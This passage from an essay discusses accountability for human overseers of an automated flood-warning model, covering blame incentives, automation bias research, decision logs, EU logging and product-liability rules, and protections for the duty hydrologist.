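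Sharma and Pursiainen warn that autonomous systems in infrastructure blur responsibility among designers, operators and owners. The person named on the duty rota is then the easiest to identify. Even if Ostrey's supplier had changed the threshold, the council had cut the night shift and a contractor had neglected the gauge, the public might first ask why the hydrologist did not press the button.

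### How fear of blame changes decisions

Fear of blame can push overseers towards the model or away from it, depending on which choice they would have to explain. For example, a hydrologist may be able to cancel a flood model's evacuation messages. If an evacuation costs a tenth of the loss it prevents, then under the cost-loss rule the hydrologist should cancel a message when the chance of a flood is below 10%. But residents will expect the hydrologist to explain a cancellation if the river floods, and will blame the computer for a false alarm, so fear of blame favours sending the message.

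Say the hydrologist considers the first outcome 100 times as bad for their career as the second. With *p* as the chance of a flood, cancelling is personally safer only when:

100*p* < 1 − *p*

That is true only when the chance is below about 1%. Between 1% and 10%, a frightened hydrologist will let the message go out even though the town would be better off without it. Training the hydrologist to trust the model less would not change this incentive, though an outsider reading the logs might mistake the behavior for automation bias.

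If the emergency plan is the accepted standard and the model is new, the same fear may lead staff to ignore the model when it is right. A hydrologist who follows the model has to defend that choice, while one who follows the plan can say that anyone would have done the same. Formal permission mattered at Lake Mendocino partly because it made acting on a forecast an accepted choice. An agency therefore cannot tell whether its staff are too trusting or too sceptical without knowing what happens to them after each kind of mistake.

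### Why responsibility still needs a name

There is some experimental evidence that people take more care when they know they will have to answer for a decision. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation bias errors than those who did not.

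Participants in the experiment had to explain their decisions to a researcher, which is much less frightening than facing a lawsuit, so the experiment is better evidence for asking overseers for reasons than for threatening them with punishment. The effect of accountability also depends on what people have to answer for. If Ostrey judged its hydrologist by how few messages were cancelled, accountability would encourage the hydrologist to obey the model more carefully.

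Spreading responsibility across a whole organisation also has dangers, as the missing duty rota in the Ahr valley showed. A named hydrologist with a phone, a deputy and clear powers would be much safer. The reply is therefore a good argument for naming someone, but that person should also have the power to affect the outcome. The council should answer for the threshold and the staffing, the supplier for its software updates, and the hydrologist for decisions made on duty with the information available.

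### Records and protections

The first protection is a written grant of authority. Ostrey's could read, "The duty hydrologist may send, change or cancel an evacuation message, and may depart from the 2.5-metre rule within the limits set by the council, if they record a reason." The council should also state how it weighs a missed flood against a needless evacuation, so that the hydrologist does not have to make that political choice alone.

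Records should show what the overseer could see at the time. When a hydrologist overrides the model, the system could save the forecast, the software version, the gauge readings and the time left to act, and the hydrologist could choose a reason from a short list and add details later. The system should save the same information when a message goes out unchanged, because otherwise only people who override the model will have to explain their decisions.

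Queensland's flood inquiry questioned whether the Wivenhoe engineers' later report accurately described the strategies they had used, and recommended investigating three of the engineers. The state's Crime and Misconduct Commission cleared them in 2012. A clear record of each change of strategy, made at the time, might have settled the question without an investigation into their honesty.

Article 26 requires users of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months. Six months could be too short even after a flood, since an inquiry may take a year to begin. For a drain that the model ranked 400th, the council would need to keep the ranking and the engineers' reasons until the drain fails or someone replaces it.

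Reviewers should first judge a decision from those records without knowing the outcome. They could give the records to several hydrologists from other towns and ask what each would have done. If half would have cancelled the message, a bad outcome is poor evidence of negligence. The town could promise to defend and indemnify an overseer who acted honestly and within their authority, but not one who was drunk on duty or falsified the log. But peer review has a weakness, because a whole profession can be slow to adopt a better method. The council should therefore use these cases to improve its rules even when nobody was at fault.

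Protecting the hydrologist should not leave flooded residents to pay for the mistake. From 9 December 2026, new EU product liability rules treat software as a product, so people can seek compensation from its maker for some kinds of harm without proving negligence. Courts may have to decide whether a wrong forecast is a defect in the software or just wrong information, which the rules do not treat as a product. So that residents don't have to wait for that decision, a town could pay for agreed kinds of loss from an insurance fund, then recover the money from the supplier if the software was defective. Residents could then repair their homes without having to prove that the person on duty was negligent.
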